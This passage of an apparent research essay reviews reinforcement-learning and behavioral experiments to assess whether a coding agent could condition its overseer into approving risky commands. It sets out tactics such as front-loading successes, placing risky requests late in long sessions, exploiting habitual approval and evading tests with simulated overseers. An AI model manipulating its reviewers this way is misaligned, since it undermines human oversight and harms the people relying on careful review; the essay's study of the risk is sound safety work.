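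Amsel and Capaldi thought partial reinforcement teaches animals to persist. In Amsel's theory, the animal learns to continue despite frustration. In Capaldi's, the memory of a recent failure becomes a cue to respond, because responding after failures has been rewarded before. *Avian Emotions* (2019) describes a similar mechanism in birds when trials are close together.

These theories suggest different remedies. If overseers keep approving because they cannot tell that the agent has become less reliable, showing them its recent failures should help. If they have learned that failures come before successes, doing so might have little effect or even encourage them to approve one more attempt.

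### When constant reward does better

Nevin and Grace argue that more frequent reward usually makes behavior stronger. In a typical experiment, a pigeon pecks a key that switches between two colors, earning food 60 times an hour under one and 20 times an hour under the other. The experimenters then disrupt the pecking by giving the pigeon free food between color periods, feeding it beforehand, or stopping the rewards (extinction). Pecking declines less under the color that went with more food, even during extinction.

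Across the experiments that Nevin and Grace review, a behavior's resistance to disruption grew roughly as the reward rate to the power 0.35, so tripling the rate would make the behavior about one and a half times as resistant.

Rewards that do not depend on a behavior can still make it more persistent. In one experiment, pecking earned food at the same rate under both colors, but under one of them the pigeons also got extra food whatever they did. They pecked more slowly under that color, but their pecking held up better against disruption. Mace and colleagues found the same pattern in adults with intellectual disabilities when a television distracted them from sorting objects. Cohen found it in college students when a puzzle book distracted them from typing.

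By analogy, an agent that does a lot of useful work between prompts might make its overseer's approvals harder to disrupt, including by a warning about a particular request. Some of that persistence would be earned trust, but the pigeon experiments suggest that some could develop regardless of whether approving produced the good results.

The partial reinforcement extinction effect, which this seems to contradict, comes from a different comparison. Nevin's pigeons alternated between two rates of partial reward, whereas the classic studies mostly gave one group constant reward and another partial reward. Nevin's explanation is that frequent reward strengthens a behavior, but constant reward also makes it obvious when the rewards have stopped. In the classic studies, the second effect outweighs the first.

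In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) measured both effects in the same people. In their first experiment, 24 students chose between two buttons 200 times. One button always gave 8 points. For the first 100 trials, the other gave either 9 points every time or an unpredictable mix of 17 and 1 that averaged 9. For the last 100 trials, it gave only 1.

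During training, students chose the better button 92% of the time if it paid steadily and 68% if it paid unpredictably. In extinction, the figures were 3% and 6%. This 3-point difference is a partial reinforcement extinction effect, but it was much smaller than the 24-point reduction that unpredictable payment caused during training. Over all 200 trials, students chose the button 48% of the time under steady payment and 36% under unpredictable payment.

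The second experiment made the other button less attractive. Unpredictable payment still reduced total choices of the promoted button, from 50% to 34%, when the other button paid 5 points, but increased them, from 51% to 58%, when the other button paid only 2.

Hochman and Erev explain this with a model in which people recall what happened after similar recent sequences of outcomes. In the best-fitting version, people compare the last four outcomes. Under steady payment, a student had never seen four bad outcomes in a row during training, and quickly learned to avoid the button once that happened. Under unpredictable payment, the student had seen that sequence about six times and had often won on the next trial.

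Making its successes unpredictable would therefore usually be a mistake for an agent rewarded for approvals. Intermittent success would help only if the overseer saw refusing as a poor alternative and the agent faced long stretches in which approving went unrewarded. The first condition is plausible, since refusing can hold up the work. The second is less plausible, because extinction took up half of the experiment and few agents fail for half of a session. Still, one algorithm trained to steer people's choices arrived at partial reinforcement on its own.

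The results may matter more for careful reading, which also needs some reward to continue. The reward comes when the overseer catches something bad, which may be rare. Approving without reading is quick and nearly always works. Hochman and Erev discuss a comparable case in which a factory supervisor rewards workers for testing each unit but can do so only when she is watching. They expect occasional rewards to be effective if the test is quick but counterproductive if it is demanding. By that reasoning, occasionally catching a problem will not be enough to keep overseers reading long, difficult requests.

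### What returns after extinction

*Resistance to Extinction*, a chapter from a university textbook, describes extinction as further learning that suppresses a behavior while leaving some of the original learning in place. An animal relearns the behavior faster than it learned it the first time. The worked example didn't account for this, because it set h back to 0 after a failure, as though the overseer had never learned to approve.

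In the worked example, one small request after a reset raises the chance of approval from 0.20 to 0.34. If the overseer relearned twice as fast, the chance would rise to 0.48, and the agent would need fewer such requests to recover from a failure. Losing files after an approval is strictly punishment rather than extinction, but the chapter treats the two as similar because mild punishment also suppresses a behavior temporarily.

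A suppressed behavior can return in several ways. In spontaneous recovery, it comes back after a break. According to the textbook chapter, this recovery peaks several hours after extinction, some of it persists for days, and repeated extinction sessions reduce it. An overseer who became strict on Friday afternoon after a bad approval might be lenient again on Monday without having seen anything reassuring.

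Renewal is the return of a behavior that has faded in one setting when the person or animal goes back to the setting where it was rewarded. According to *Minding the Gap* (2021), which discusses addiction treatment, learned responses spread readily to new settings, while extinction tends to stay tied to the setting where it happened. A developer who had learned to be careful with an agent on a payments system might therefore still approve quickly in an older project.

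In reinstatement, a reminder of the original training is enough to bring back a faded response. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (2023) gives the example of a mild threat that restores a rodent's fear of a signal. The counterpart for approvals would be a single impressive success that restores the overseer's old readiness to approve everything, though this extrapolates far from a result about fear in rodents.

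Resurgence may be the form of relapse most relevant to review work. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) studied it in people in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, and define it as the return of an extinguished behavior when conditions worsen for the behavior that replaced it. After approving a bad change without reading it, an overseer may start to read every change. If weeks of reading turn up nothing, reading is no longer rewarded, and quick approval may return.

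Clinicians sometimes treat destructive behavior by teaching the person to ask for things instead. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (2018) found that the behavior often returned, at times to clinically unacceptable levels, when therapists began rewarding the requests less often. Similarly, if a company praised careful review for a month and then stopped, its reviewers might return to their old habits.

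### Bursts at the start of extinction

When a behavior's rewards stop, it sometimes increases before it declines. Textbooks often present this extinction burst as typical, but how often researchers find it depends on how they define it. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only if the behavior exceeded its highest level before treatment, when it was still rewarded, and found bursts relatively uncommon. The 2018 study of resurgence found increases more often, partly because it compared each step only with the step before, when treatment had already reduced the behavior.

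Extinction bursts can also show up as more forceful responses. *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* (2025) compared how hard people pressed a button in the last minute of reward and the first minute of extinction. The experimenters chose the first minute because earlier work had found that bursts of force became less likely after 30 seconds. However, three of ten participants in the yoked groups had also pressed hard at the start of sessions while rewards were still available, so some apparent bursts may come from restarting after a break.

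If approving suddenly stopped moving the work forward, an overseer might approve faster for a minute or two, or let the agent try the same command again. A brief rise in approvals would then be a sign that extinction was starting, and someone looking only at the approval rate could mistake it for growing trust.

### Instructions can override schedules

Adults in these experiments often respond more to what they have been told, or to rules they have made up, than to the rewards. Matthews, Shimoff, Catania and Sagvolden showed this in 1977 with college students who pressed a telegraph key for points they could exchange for money. One student in each pair was on a variable-ratio schedule, and the other was on an interval schedule that delivered rewards at the same times.

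When experimenters used Skinner's shaping procedure to teach students to press a key, those on the ratio schedule pressed faster, as pigeons do. The difference did not appear reliably when an experimenter demonstrated how to press the key.

Overseers almost always start with instructions. A developer who knows that the company forbids agents to delete a production database may refuse such requests however many harmless ones came before. The same insensitivity to experience could also lead someone who was told that the agent is reliable and needs only a quick check to keep checking quickly after it has become unreliable.

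People also misjudge how much their own responses achieve. In an experiment by Jenkins and Ward that Gore describes, participants' ratings of how much their choices controlled an outcome followed the number of successes and were unrelated to their actual control. James and colleagues found a milder version of this error when their slot-machine players went on to test an imaginary drug. The players judged the drug effective even though patients recovered 80% of the time with or without it, but they became more accurate with practice. Similarly, an overseer who approves everything while an agent does good work could come to overestimate their own judgment.

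### How much of this is habit

Psychologists use "habit" more strictly than the worked example did. They call an action a habit if it continues after the person has stopped wanting its result. The standard test is to train the action, make its result worthless, and see whether the person carries on.

Rats form habits like this when experimenters train them long enough, but habits are harder to induce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do so. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), which reviews work on animals and people, notes many studies in which actions stayed responsive to the value of their outcomes even after extensive training.

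Some apparent demonstrations of habit may also be mistaken. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that if an experiment does not reduce the value of an outcome enough, people keep responding because they still want it, and researchers mistake this for a habit. Similarly, an overseer who keeps approving quickly after a vague security bulletin may appear to be acting out of habit but still believe that quick approval is worth the risk.

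Approvals over months of daily work could still create habits that laboratory training does not, but approval shaping doesn't depend on them. It is enough that the overseer has learned to expect approvals to turn out well, the kind of expectation measured by Humphreys and by Lewis and Duncan. An overseer with this expectation should become stricter on learning that approvals have been causing harm, but has no reason to do so if the harm stays hidden.

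## Experiments in which the supervised party trained the supervisor

In the experiments with slot machines and telegraph keys, somebody outside the task set the rewards. An overseer, however, is rewarded or annoyed by the work of the agent they are there to control. Psychologists have studied interviewers, parents and teachers in a similar position, and computer scientists have studied people training a simple learning program.

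### The double agents

In the 1950s and 1960s, many psychologists experimented with verbal conditioning, in which an experimenter uses small signs of approval to get a person to say certain things more often. Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer reversed the roles in 1969. They told an interviewer that he was the experimenter and that his task was to reinforce a particular movement by the interviewee. In fact, the interviewee was the experimenter, and made the desired movement to reward the interviewer for choosing one verbal prompt over another.

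The interviewee reversed the relative rates of the two prompts seven times. Boredom or a drift in conversational style could explain a single change, but could hardly explain repeated reversals that followed the interviewee's rewards. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the interviewer often and found no sign that he had noticed any change in his own speech. He had noticed that his success in reinforcing the movement varied, but his explanations for this were all irrelevant.

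A developer wants progress much as the interviewer wanted the movement. If an agent's work went smoothly after quick approvals and stalled after questions, the developer might ask fewer questions and still feel in charge. Unlike the interviewee, who followed a deliberate plan, an agent would have to learn a similar pattern through training.

In 1970, Rosenfeld and Baer replaced the human partner with a tape recording. Researchers at the time suspected that experimenters' hopes and expectations affected the results of verbal conditioning studies, and a recording, unlike a live partner, could not give cues by smiling or hesitating. The procedure still changed the form of request that two subjects used. So a partner can influence a person without understanding them, although here the researchers had designed the pattern of replies.

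These samples are tiny. Rosenfeld and Baer acknowledged that the 1969 procedure worked better on some people than on others, and suggested that the setting and the person's other uses for the chosen phrases might explain the difference. They concluded only that such conditioning can happen without awareness in some people. The seven reversals are good evidence about one interviewer, but they do not show how many others would have responded the same way.

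Differences between people would not necessarily protect a company's overseers, because training usually pools reactions from many users. A sequence of requests that made a few users more lenient would still raise average approval, unless it irritated enough of the others.

### Whether people have to notice

Rosenfeld and Baer joined an argument dating back to Greenspoon's 1950 experiment, described in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*. Greenspoon rewarded plural nouns with "mmm-hmmm", and the subjects began to say more of them. They could report neither the reward nor the change in their speech.

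Critics replied that people in such experiments work out what the experimenter wants and then supply it. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* tested this with a common procedure in which the experimenter typically says "good" when a subject begins a sentence with certain pronouns. The study measured awareness with a new objective instrument because critics had faulted interviews. Only the aware subjects improved. Subjects who went through more trials did no better than those who had fewer, which counts against the idea that each "good" strengthens the response automatically.

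According to Rosenfeld and Baer, the usual method may produce this result by itself. Someone who knows they are the subject of an experiment, and hears "good" after some sentences but not others, will naturally try to work out why. The interviewer in Rosenfeld and Baer's study was focused on conditioning someone else and had less reason to look for a pattern in his own behavior.

The argument has continued in research on a simpler kind of learning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another. Greenwald and De Houwer's *Unconscious Conditioning* (2017) lists three objections to claims that people learn such connections unconsciously. The apparent learning may come from something other than the pairing, such as a general increase in sensitivity to the stimuli. Some findings have failed to replicate. Many experiments also measured awareness poorly, so that people who knew about the connection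 appeared not to. De Houwer had published doubts about unconscious conditioning and agreed to be a coauthor only if the effect could be reproduced at Ghent University, which happened in 2013.

In a series of experiments, a meaningless string of consonants such as GKQX flashed up just before a word or name that people had to classify very quickly, for example as male or female. During training, each string always came before the same category. The researchers then broke the connection and counted errors. In 14 experiments they hid the strings between visual masks so that most people could not see them, and people still made more errors when a string came before the "wrong" category. In six further experiments with clearly visible strings and a longer interval before the word, people who were unaware of the connection showed no conditioning.

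This is evidence against the critics that unconscious learning exists, but it tells us little about approvals. The effect was on split-second classifications, and nobody learned to choose an action because it was rewarded. A permission prompt is also plainly visible and stays on the screen, so it is more like the stimuli in the experiments where learning required awareness. For rewarded behavior in ordinary conversation, the double-agent studies remain the more relevant evidence against the critics, but they involve very few people.

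Approval shaping doesn't require unconscious learning. A developer may approve a command because they know the agent will reword a refused command and ask again. Awareness matters more for detecting the problem, because if overseers' standards can slip without their noticing, asking them whether they have become more lenient will miss some of the change.

### Caregivers and crying dolls

Parents supervise their children, but the children's behavior also rewards and punishes the parents. Stocco and Thompson (2015), in *Contingency analysis of caregiver behavior*, review evidence that a child's behavior both prompts and reinforces parents' actions, and note that researchers know little about the contingencies involved. Because experimenters cannot control when a real baby cries, several have used dolls.

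Thompson et al. (2011), in *The role of negative reinforcement in infant caregiving*, asked 11 undergraduates to look after a baby doll while a recording of crying played. The researchers chose a caregiving response, such as rocking, that stopped the crying and could also prevent it. This negative reinforcement controlled the caregiving of nine students. Nine students also went through a period when nothing they did stopped the crying. Two of them kept using the response that had worked before until the researchers began to reinforce a different kind of care.

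Tye (2014), in *Negative Reinforcement in Infant Care Simulation*, repeated the procedure with three people and a computerized doll. Two of the three stopped using the response that had worked before once nothing they did would end the crying. Witts and Bruzek (2022), in *An Analogue Assessment of Caregiver Escape from Infant Crying*, report that in the same study, when feeding no longer ended the crying, people mostly rocked the doll about as long as they had when rocking did end it. An earlier simulation by Bruzek, Thompson and Peters (2009) studied this kind of resurgence.

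Failure can also make people try something new. Witts and Bruzek describe a 2019 experiment by Chen and others with 60 couples who had babies two to four months old. When parents' attempts to calm a simulated infant failed, 47 of 59 parents (80%) tried something else, compared with 32 of 61 (52%) when the attempts succeeded. An overseer whose refusals don't stop a request is in the position of the parents whose attempts failed, and the most obvious alternative to refusing is approving.

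When a child stops crying, that reinforces whatever the caregiver just did, whether it was harmful or kind. Witts and Bruzek cite a review of French court cases in which 29 people had confessed to injuring a child. All of them reported shaking the child, and for many the shaking had stopped the crying. Similarly, approving a permission prompt closes it whether or not the approval was a good decision.

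Witts and Bruzek also tried Skinner's shaping procedure on adults. They put a motion sensor in a doll and had seven college students look after it for two one-hour periods. The doll's crying stopped when a student moved it at a rate within a set range. After three quick successes in a row, the required range changed. No student advanced far enough to reach the second type of cry the researchers had planned.

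The rules were strict, so this is only weak evidence that gradual shaping of adults is hard. An agent rewarded for approvals has an easier task because overseers already know how to approve, and the agent only needs to make them do it more often. The students had to find a narrow range of movement that nobody had described to them.

### Children who changed what adults taught

In the doll experiments, researchers decided when the crying would stop. Carr, Taylor and Robinson studied real children in *The Effects of Severe Behavior Problems in Children on the Teaching Behavior of Adults* (1991). They asked 12 adults to teach four pairs of children. In each pair, one child had problem behavior and the other typically had none. The children with problem behavior had tantrums, attacked others or hurt themselves when an adult tried to teach them, but not at other times.

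The adults spent more time teaching the children without problem behavior. When they did teach a child with problem behavior, they covered a narrower range of tasks, usually ones that set off fewer outbursts. This is closer to supervision than calming a doll is, because the children's behavior reduced the adults' demands. An overseer also makes demands, such as asking an agent to explain a command or split up a large change. If these demands regularly led to long delays or confused replies, the overseer might start making only requests that caused no trouble.

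Carr and colleagues could not randomly assign which children would have tantrums, so other differences between the children may also have influenced the adults. Avoiding tasks that provoke self-injury may also be sensible teaching. The study does establish that the adults taught differently depending on the child, even though every adult had the same assignment.

### People training a Tetris program

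In a 2012 experiment that Knox, Glass and colleagues described in *How humans teach agents*, the supervised party was a computer program. University students watched it play Tetris, the falling-block game, and pressed one key to reward a placement and another to punish it. The program learned to predict this feedback and normally chose the placement with the best predicted feedback. It considered only immediate feedback, so it had no incentive of its own to train the student.

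The researchers therefore programmed the manipulation by hand. For 30 students, the program chose worse placements when the student's feedback became less frequent. It tracked this frequency with a running average in which the latest placement soon carried about 80% of the weight, so it reacted almost at once. For another 19 students, it always chose the placement it rated highest. A further 30 formed a yoked control group, in which each student's program chose bad placements according to how often a partner in the first group gave feedback. These students also saw bad placements, but how often they gave feedback themselves did not affect when those placements occurred.

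Knox and colleagues expected the reactive program to get the most feedback, as a child who acts up gets attention. But across all the students, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The program that always played its best learned to play significantly better than the other two.

The predicted order appeared only among students who had trained their programs well, a subset of 10, 16 and 10 people in the reactive, best-move and yoked groups. In this subset, the reactive program received the most feedback, but its lead over the best-move program was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Selecting people by training outcome also undoes the benefit of random assignment, because the program's misbehavior may have affected who succeeded.

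The paper's introduction presents the increase as a result, but these numbers are not strong enough to establish it. The important comparison for approval shaping is between the reactive and yoked groups, because it separates a response to the student's own behavior from a response to bad play in general. The reactive group's average was also higher than the yoked group's, but the paper reports no significance test for that difference.

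Another experiment in the paper compared 27 students who knew they were teaching the program with 30 who thought they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced equally good players. The researchers calculated that the data favored no difference over a difference by more than four to one. Developers may not know when their clicks become training data, and this result gives some reason to doubt that telling them would change how often they react.

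Instructions seem to have had a clearer effect. After the teaching experiment, the researchers told students to press a key if they felt it was necessary, instead of when the program made a good or bad move. Feedback dropped, although this compares two experiments rather than conditions within one. None of the measurements concerned leniency. A student who responds more often may be rewarding more, punishing more or both.

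### Trained staff

Most of the people in these studies were students or parents, and a professional reviewer might be harder to influence. Two small studies of people with relevant training provide little evidence of this. In *Resurgence of Caregiver and Therapist Responses*, Wiggins (2020) tested three registered behavior technicians, who carry out behavioral treatment plans, in classrooms. All three showed resurgence of earlier responses. In a companion experiment with three undergraduates, only one ever behaved in the way that brought the programmed consequence, and that student also showed resurgence. Reinforcement cannot work on a response that a person never makes, but this limit would rarely apply to overseers because practically all of them approve something.

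Williams, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding a laboratory model for evaluating relapse of caregiver nonadherence*, studied whether caregivers kept following a newly learned treatment plan. The caregivers first gave instructions in a home-like room to an actor who imitated the difficult behavior of children in treatment. They then learned the plan in a clinical room, while the actor's behavior gradually improved. When they went back to the home-like room and the actor became difficult again, every caregiver returned to errors such as giving in. Because the room and the actor's behavior changed together, either could have caused the errors to return. A reviewer who follows a careful procedure during training with a cooperative agent faces both changes when returning to an ordinary project with a troublesome agent.

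Taken with the double-agent studies, these results make the first two conditions for approval shaping plausible. People in charge respond to what has worked for them before, and the party they supervise can influence what works. The evidence from professionals, though, concerns people managing difficult behavior face to face, and a crying infant or a child in distress is far harder to ignore than a permission prompt. Reviewers of software often have written rules, colleagues who see their decisions, and time to come back to a request later. None of these experiments gave such reviewers requests to approve or refuse, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

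## Experiments in which algorithms steered people's choices

The Tetris program played badly when feedback dropped because researchers had programmed it to. An agent that learned to shape its overseer's approval would have to find an effective pattern through training, without being given one. In several other experiments, researchers gave an algorithm the goal of getting people to behave a certain way and left it to work out how.

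### A network trained on a model of people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used three tasks. In the simplest, a person picks one of two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face after a pick means the person earned a cent, and a sad face means they earned nothing. Before each pick, a hidden algorithm determines whether each square will pay. The algorithm's goal is to get the person to pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

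The algorithm has to assign a reward to each square on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so it cannot reward only the target. Anyone who picked the same square every time would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was. But people see only the outcome of the square they picked, so they never learn about a reward assigned to the other one.

Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one trial to the next, to these records. The network updates its state using a person's latest choice and outcome, then gives the probability of each possible next choice. The researchers found that a network with ten units was enough.

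They then froze this simulated person and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. On each trial the adversary could reward the target, the other square, both or neither. It earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target, and training maximized its total over the whole game, so an early reward could get credit for much later choices. Training took hundreds of thousands of iterations, which would have been impractical with real people.

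Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first network updated its state as each person made choices, and the adversary used that state to set the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person. The researchers suggest the drop may reflect differences between the people they modeled and the people they tested.

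### The adversary's tactics

Dezfouli and colleagues examined individual games against the simulated person to find out how the adversary worked. In one, the adversary first rewarded the target continuously. Once the simulated person settled on it, the adversary began assigning rewards to the other square, which used up that square's quota while the simulated person wasn't choosing it. The adversary also switched the target to partial reinforcement, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the choices. When the simulated person strayed to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

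Another simulated player tended to alternate between the two squares. After choosing the non-target square and getting nothing, this player usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary put the non-target square's reward on that next trial, so the player kept missing it.

Partial reinforcement was useful here because rewards were limited. Students in Hochman and Erev's study chose a button more often when it paid steadily, so an adversary with unlimited rewards would have had little reason to ration them. A coding agent's visible successes are also limited, because it cannot make every approval produce a passing test, but it has some control over when they come. If it acted like the adversary, it would deliver several early in a session and then spread out the rest.

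The hidden rewards are also roughly like the harm that an overseer could have prevented by refusing. An agent could make its most harmful requests while the overseer was in the habit of approving, and the overseer might never find out what a refusal would have prevented.

### The choice engineering competition

The game with two squares came from a contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design the reward schedule that would most strongly bias people toward one of two options. Each schedule again had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 trials. The contest was meant to test whether quantitative models of learning would do better than psychological rules of thumb, such as giving the first rewards extra weight.

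Each entrant could submit one schedule to each of two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that set the next trial's rewards based on the person's earlier choices and outcomes. The organizers gave entrants data from 400 people for tuning their models, and planned to test the better schedules on more people than the weaker ones.

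*Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competing academic teams, reports that the organizers tested the teams' schedules on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers. That team's dynamic program, RaCaS, led people to choose the promoted option 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry in either track. The team's static schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from the static winner's result.

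The published accounts appear to disagree about which method won. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the engineering approach, based on quantitative models, was the most successful. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies in human choice, including inertia and exploration. RaCaS, however, began as a psychological hunch. Both accounts could be right if the CATIE schedule won the static track and RaCaS won the dynamic one, but the university's announcement does not report the tracks separately.

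Whichever method produced them, the results are close to those of Dezfouli and colleagues. A program two researchers designed by hand and a network trained against a simulated person both led people to choose the target option about 70% of the time. The experiments used different participants, so the difference between 69.8% and 70% isn't meaningful. An agent might not need a sophisticated model of its overseer if a fairly simple pattern could work as well.

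### The pull of a pattern

The idea for RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") came from the remarks of colleagues who tried the team's static schedules. They kept saying they had figured out the logic, and the team began to suspect that people enjoy predicting a pattern as well as earning rewards. The promoted option gave rewards at regular intervals, which grew longer as the person stuck with it. If the person switched to the other option, the sequence became unpredictable for a while.

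In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that people preferred the regular option by two to one, even though this preference put them at a relative disadvantage. They conclude that people value regularity itself and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete.

This claim is tentative because RaCaS also changed when the rewards arrived. People who stayed with the promoted option could collect the next reward on time, while those who left it met a less predictable sequence, so ordinary reinforcement could explain some of the preference. *Behind RaCaS* lists reinforcement, predictability and a sense of control among the explanations that future work should separate.

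If regularity does attract people, an agent might influence its overseer through the pattern of its requests as well as their number. The worked example omits this because its habit strength h depends only on the number of approved small requests. Suppose a coding agent always asks to edit two files and then to run the tests, which pass. A developer used to this pattern might approve a risky command as the third request because that request is usually harmless. An agent could also break the pattern after a refusal, as RaCaS did after a switch. But developers might have good reasons to encourage regularity, since a predictable agent is easier to work with.

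### Strategies built for the wrong learner

A schedule can work well on one kind of learner and badly on another. Dan and Loewenstein showed this in simulations by optimizing some schedules for a Q-learner and others for CATIE, then testing them all on a Q-learner. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly trained one adversary on a Q-learner and another on their simulated person, then tested each on the learner the other had trained on.

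| Source | Schedule designed for | Tested on | Choices of the promoted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Loewenstein, static | No particular model (promoted option's rewards first, the other's last) | Q-learner | 55% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, static | Q-learner | Q-learner | 64% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, static | CATIE | Q-learner | 53% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, dynamic | Q-learner | Q-learner | 70% |
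| Dan and Loewenstein, dynamic | CATIE | Q-learner | 52% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Q-learner | Q-learner | 73.4% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Simulated person | Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Q-learner | Simulated person | 58.1% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Simulated person | Simulated person | 76.4% |

The schedules lost most of their effect on models they weren't designed for, and those designed for CATIE did worse on a Q-learner than the simple rule of putting the target square's rewards first. The adversary also used different tactics against a Q-learner. It needed only a few rewards on the target in the first half of the game, as long as the other square gave no rewards then. Toward the end, it assigned most of the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often.

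An agent trained only with simulated overseers might therefore learn a strategy that fails on real ones. This offers less protection when a company trains on its actual users' reactions, because those contain information about how the users learn. A test for approval shaping can also mislead if its simulated overseer learns differently from people, because the agent may look harmless in the test and still influence its real overseers.

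### Rare signals placed late

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people watched a series of 350 signals and pressed the space bar for most of them. About one in ten was a "no-go" signal, which had a different shape and meant they should not press. This task resembles reviewing permission prompts more closely than choosing between squares does, because the usual response is nearly always correct and the person has to hold it back occasionally.

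Here the adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it had no information about how the person was responding. It trained against a network fitted to 770 people who had seen the no-go signals in random order. The researchers then tested it on 139 other people, who made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the average of 9.5 under random order. Errors included failures to press as well as wrong presses, and the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more.

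The adversary spread the no-go signals across the task but placed more of them toward the end, because people in the original data had been more likely to press wrongly late in the task. Putting all of them at the end would probably have backfired, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly.

An agent could do something similar by saving risky requests for the end of a long session. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so agents seem to have this opportunity. But it would count as approval shaping only if the agent made the overseer less careful, rather than waiting for that to happen. The go/no-go experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The adversary may have exploited a decline that would have happened anyway, or the long early stretch with few no-go signals may have strengthened the habit of pressing.

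### Generosity that paid off later

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could send some of it to a trustee. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The adversary played the trustee. Its simulated investor was modeled on the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

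One version of the adversary was rewarded for what it kept over all ten rounds. If it had considered only the current round, it would never have repaid anything. Instead, it learned to begin with large repayments and then cut them sharply. When an investor sent very little early on, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. In the last round it returned nothing. With 209 new people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

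The trust game is the closest experimental match to the worked example, in which an agent used its first few slots on requests that earned nothing. In both cases, the agent gives something up early to change how a person responds later. The game adds evidence that reinforcement learning can find such a strategy without anyone suggesting it, and that the strategy also works on people who were not involved in the training.

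Another version of the adversary learned to be fair. It received no reward until the end, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. Like the selfish version, it repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage investment, but it later adjusted its repayments to bring the totals close together. For example, when an investor sent 10 units, it tended to return about 30% of the tripled amount, which left both players with around 20. In games with 155 people, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random or the selfish trustee. Both versions used the same method, and only the reward determined whether the trustee exploited the investor's trust.

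### What happened after unrewarded choices

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalyzed choices from the two-square and no-go tasks with even smaller networks, which had four units. These networks were simple enough that the researchers could take any event, such as choosing a square and getting nothing, and calculate where a person's preference would settle if the event kept repeating. They call this a fixed point.

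The fixed point after unrewarded choices was −0.24 without the adversary and +1.11 with it. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing the promoted square, the person's chance of choosing it would settle at about 44% in the first case and 75% in the second. Repeated failure would normally make people slightly prefer the other square, but under the adversary's schedule they would keep favoring the promoted one. An overseer influenced in the same way would keep approving commands through a run of them that achieved nothing.

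A fixed point is calculated for a long unbroken series of the same signal, which people may never see. The fixed point for no-go signals also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, but the people in that task made only about two more errors out of 350 signals. No-go signals were rare, so nobody saw a long unbroken series of them.

The analysis classed 36% of people as resistant. They had been nearly indifferent at baseline, and baseline preferences predicted how susceptible a person would be (r = −0.60). That correlation needs some caution. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, people who start low have more room to rise, so a negative relationship would appear even if final preferences were unrelated to baseline ones. The slope would then be −1, and the measured slope was −0.86. George and colleagues nevertheless propose checking logs for shifted fixed points to audit reward schedules.

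### Learning to influence people from recordings

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a simulated person to train their adversary, and earlier work in robotics and games had often relied on scripted partners. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent could instead learn to influence people from recordings of people working together.

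The experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The researchers recorded 25 games between pairs of people. They then changed the scoring, for instance by doubling the points if the agent's human partner delivered the soup. The partner didn't know about the bonus.

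The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients. In the game the researchers illustrate, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. No one in the recordings had passed a plate this way, but some people had put a plate down and others had picked up a nearby plate. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on stored data without further interaction, could combine these two behaviors. Soup served by the partner earned points, so the algorithm assigned value to situations in which the partner held a plate, then to situations in which a plate was nearby, and finally to the act of putting one there.

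Ten people took part in the tests. The agent averaged about 220 points in the delivery game, around 50% more than the best alternative methods, according to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*. In a game that gave a bonus for tomato soup, the agent scored about 165, roughly double what the alternatives scored.

A modified agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. When tomatoes were worth more, it blocked the way to the onions until the partner turned to tomatoes, then went back to its own work. To check whether the agent's success depended on changing its partner, Hong and colleagues paired each type of agent with a scripted cook who always took onions. With that cook, the modified agent did no better than the others. Scores with real partners also rose between the first and last 100 steps of a game.

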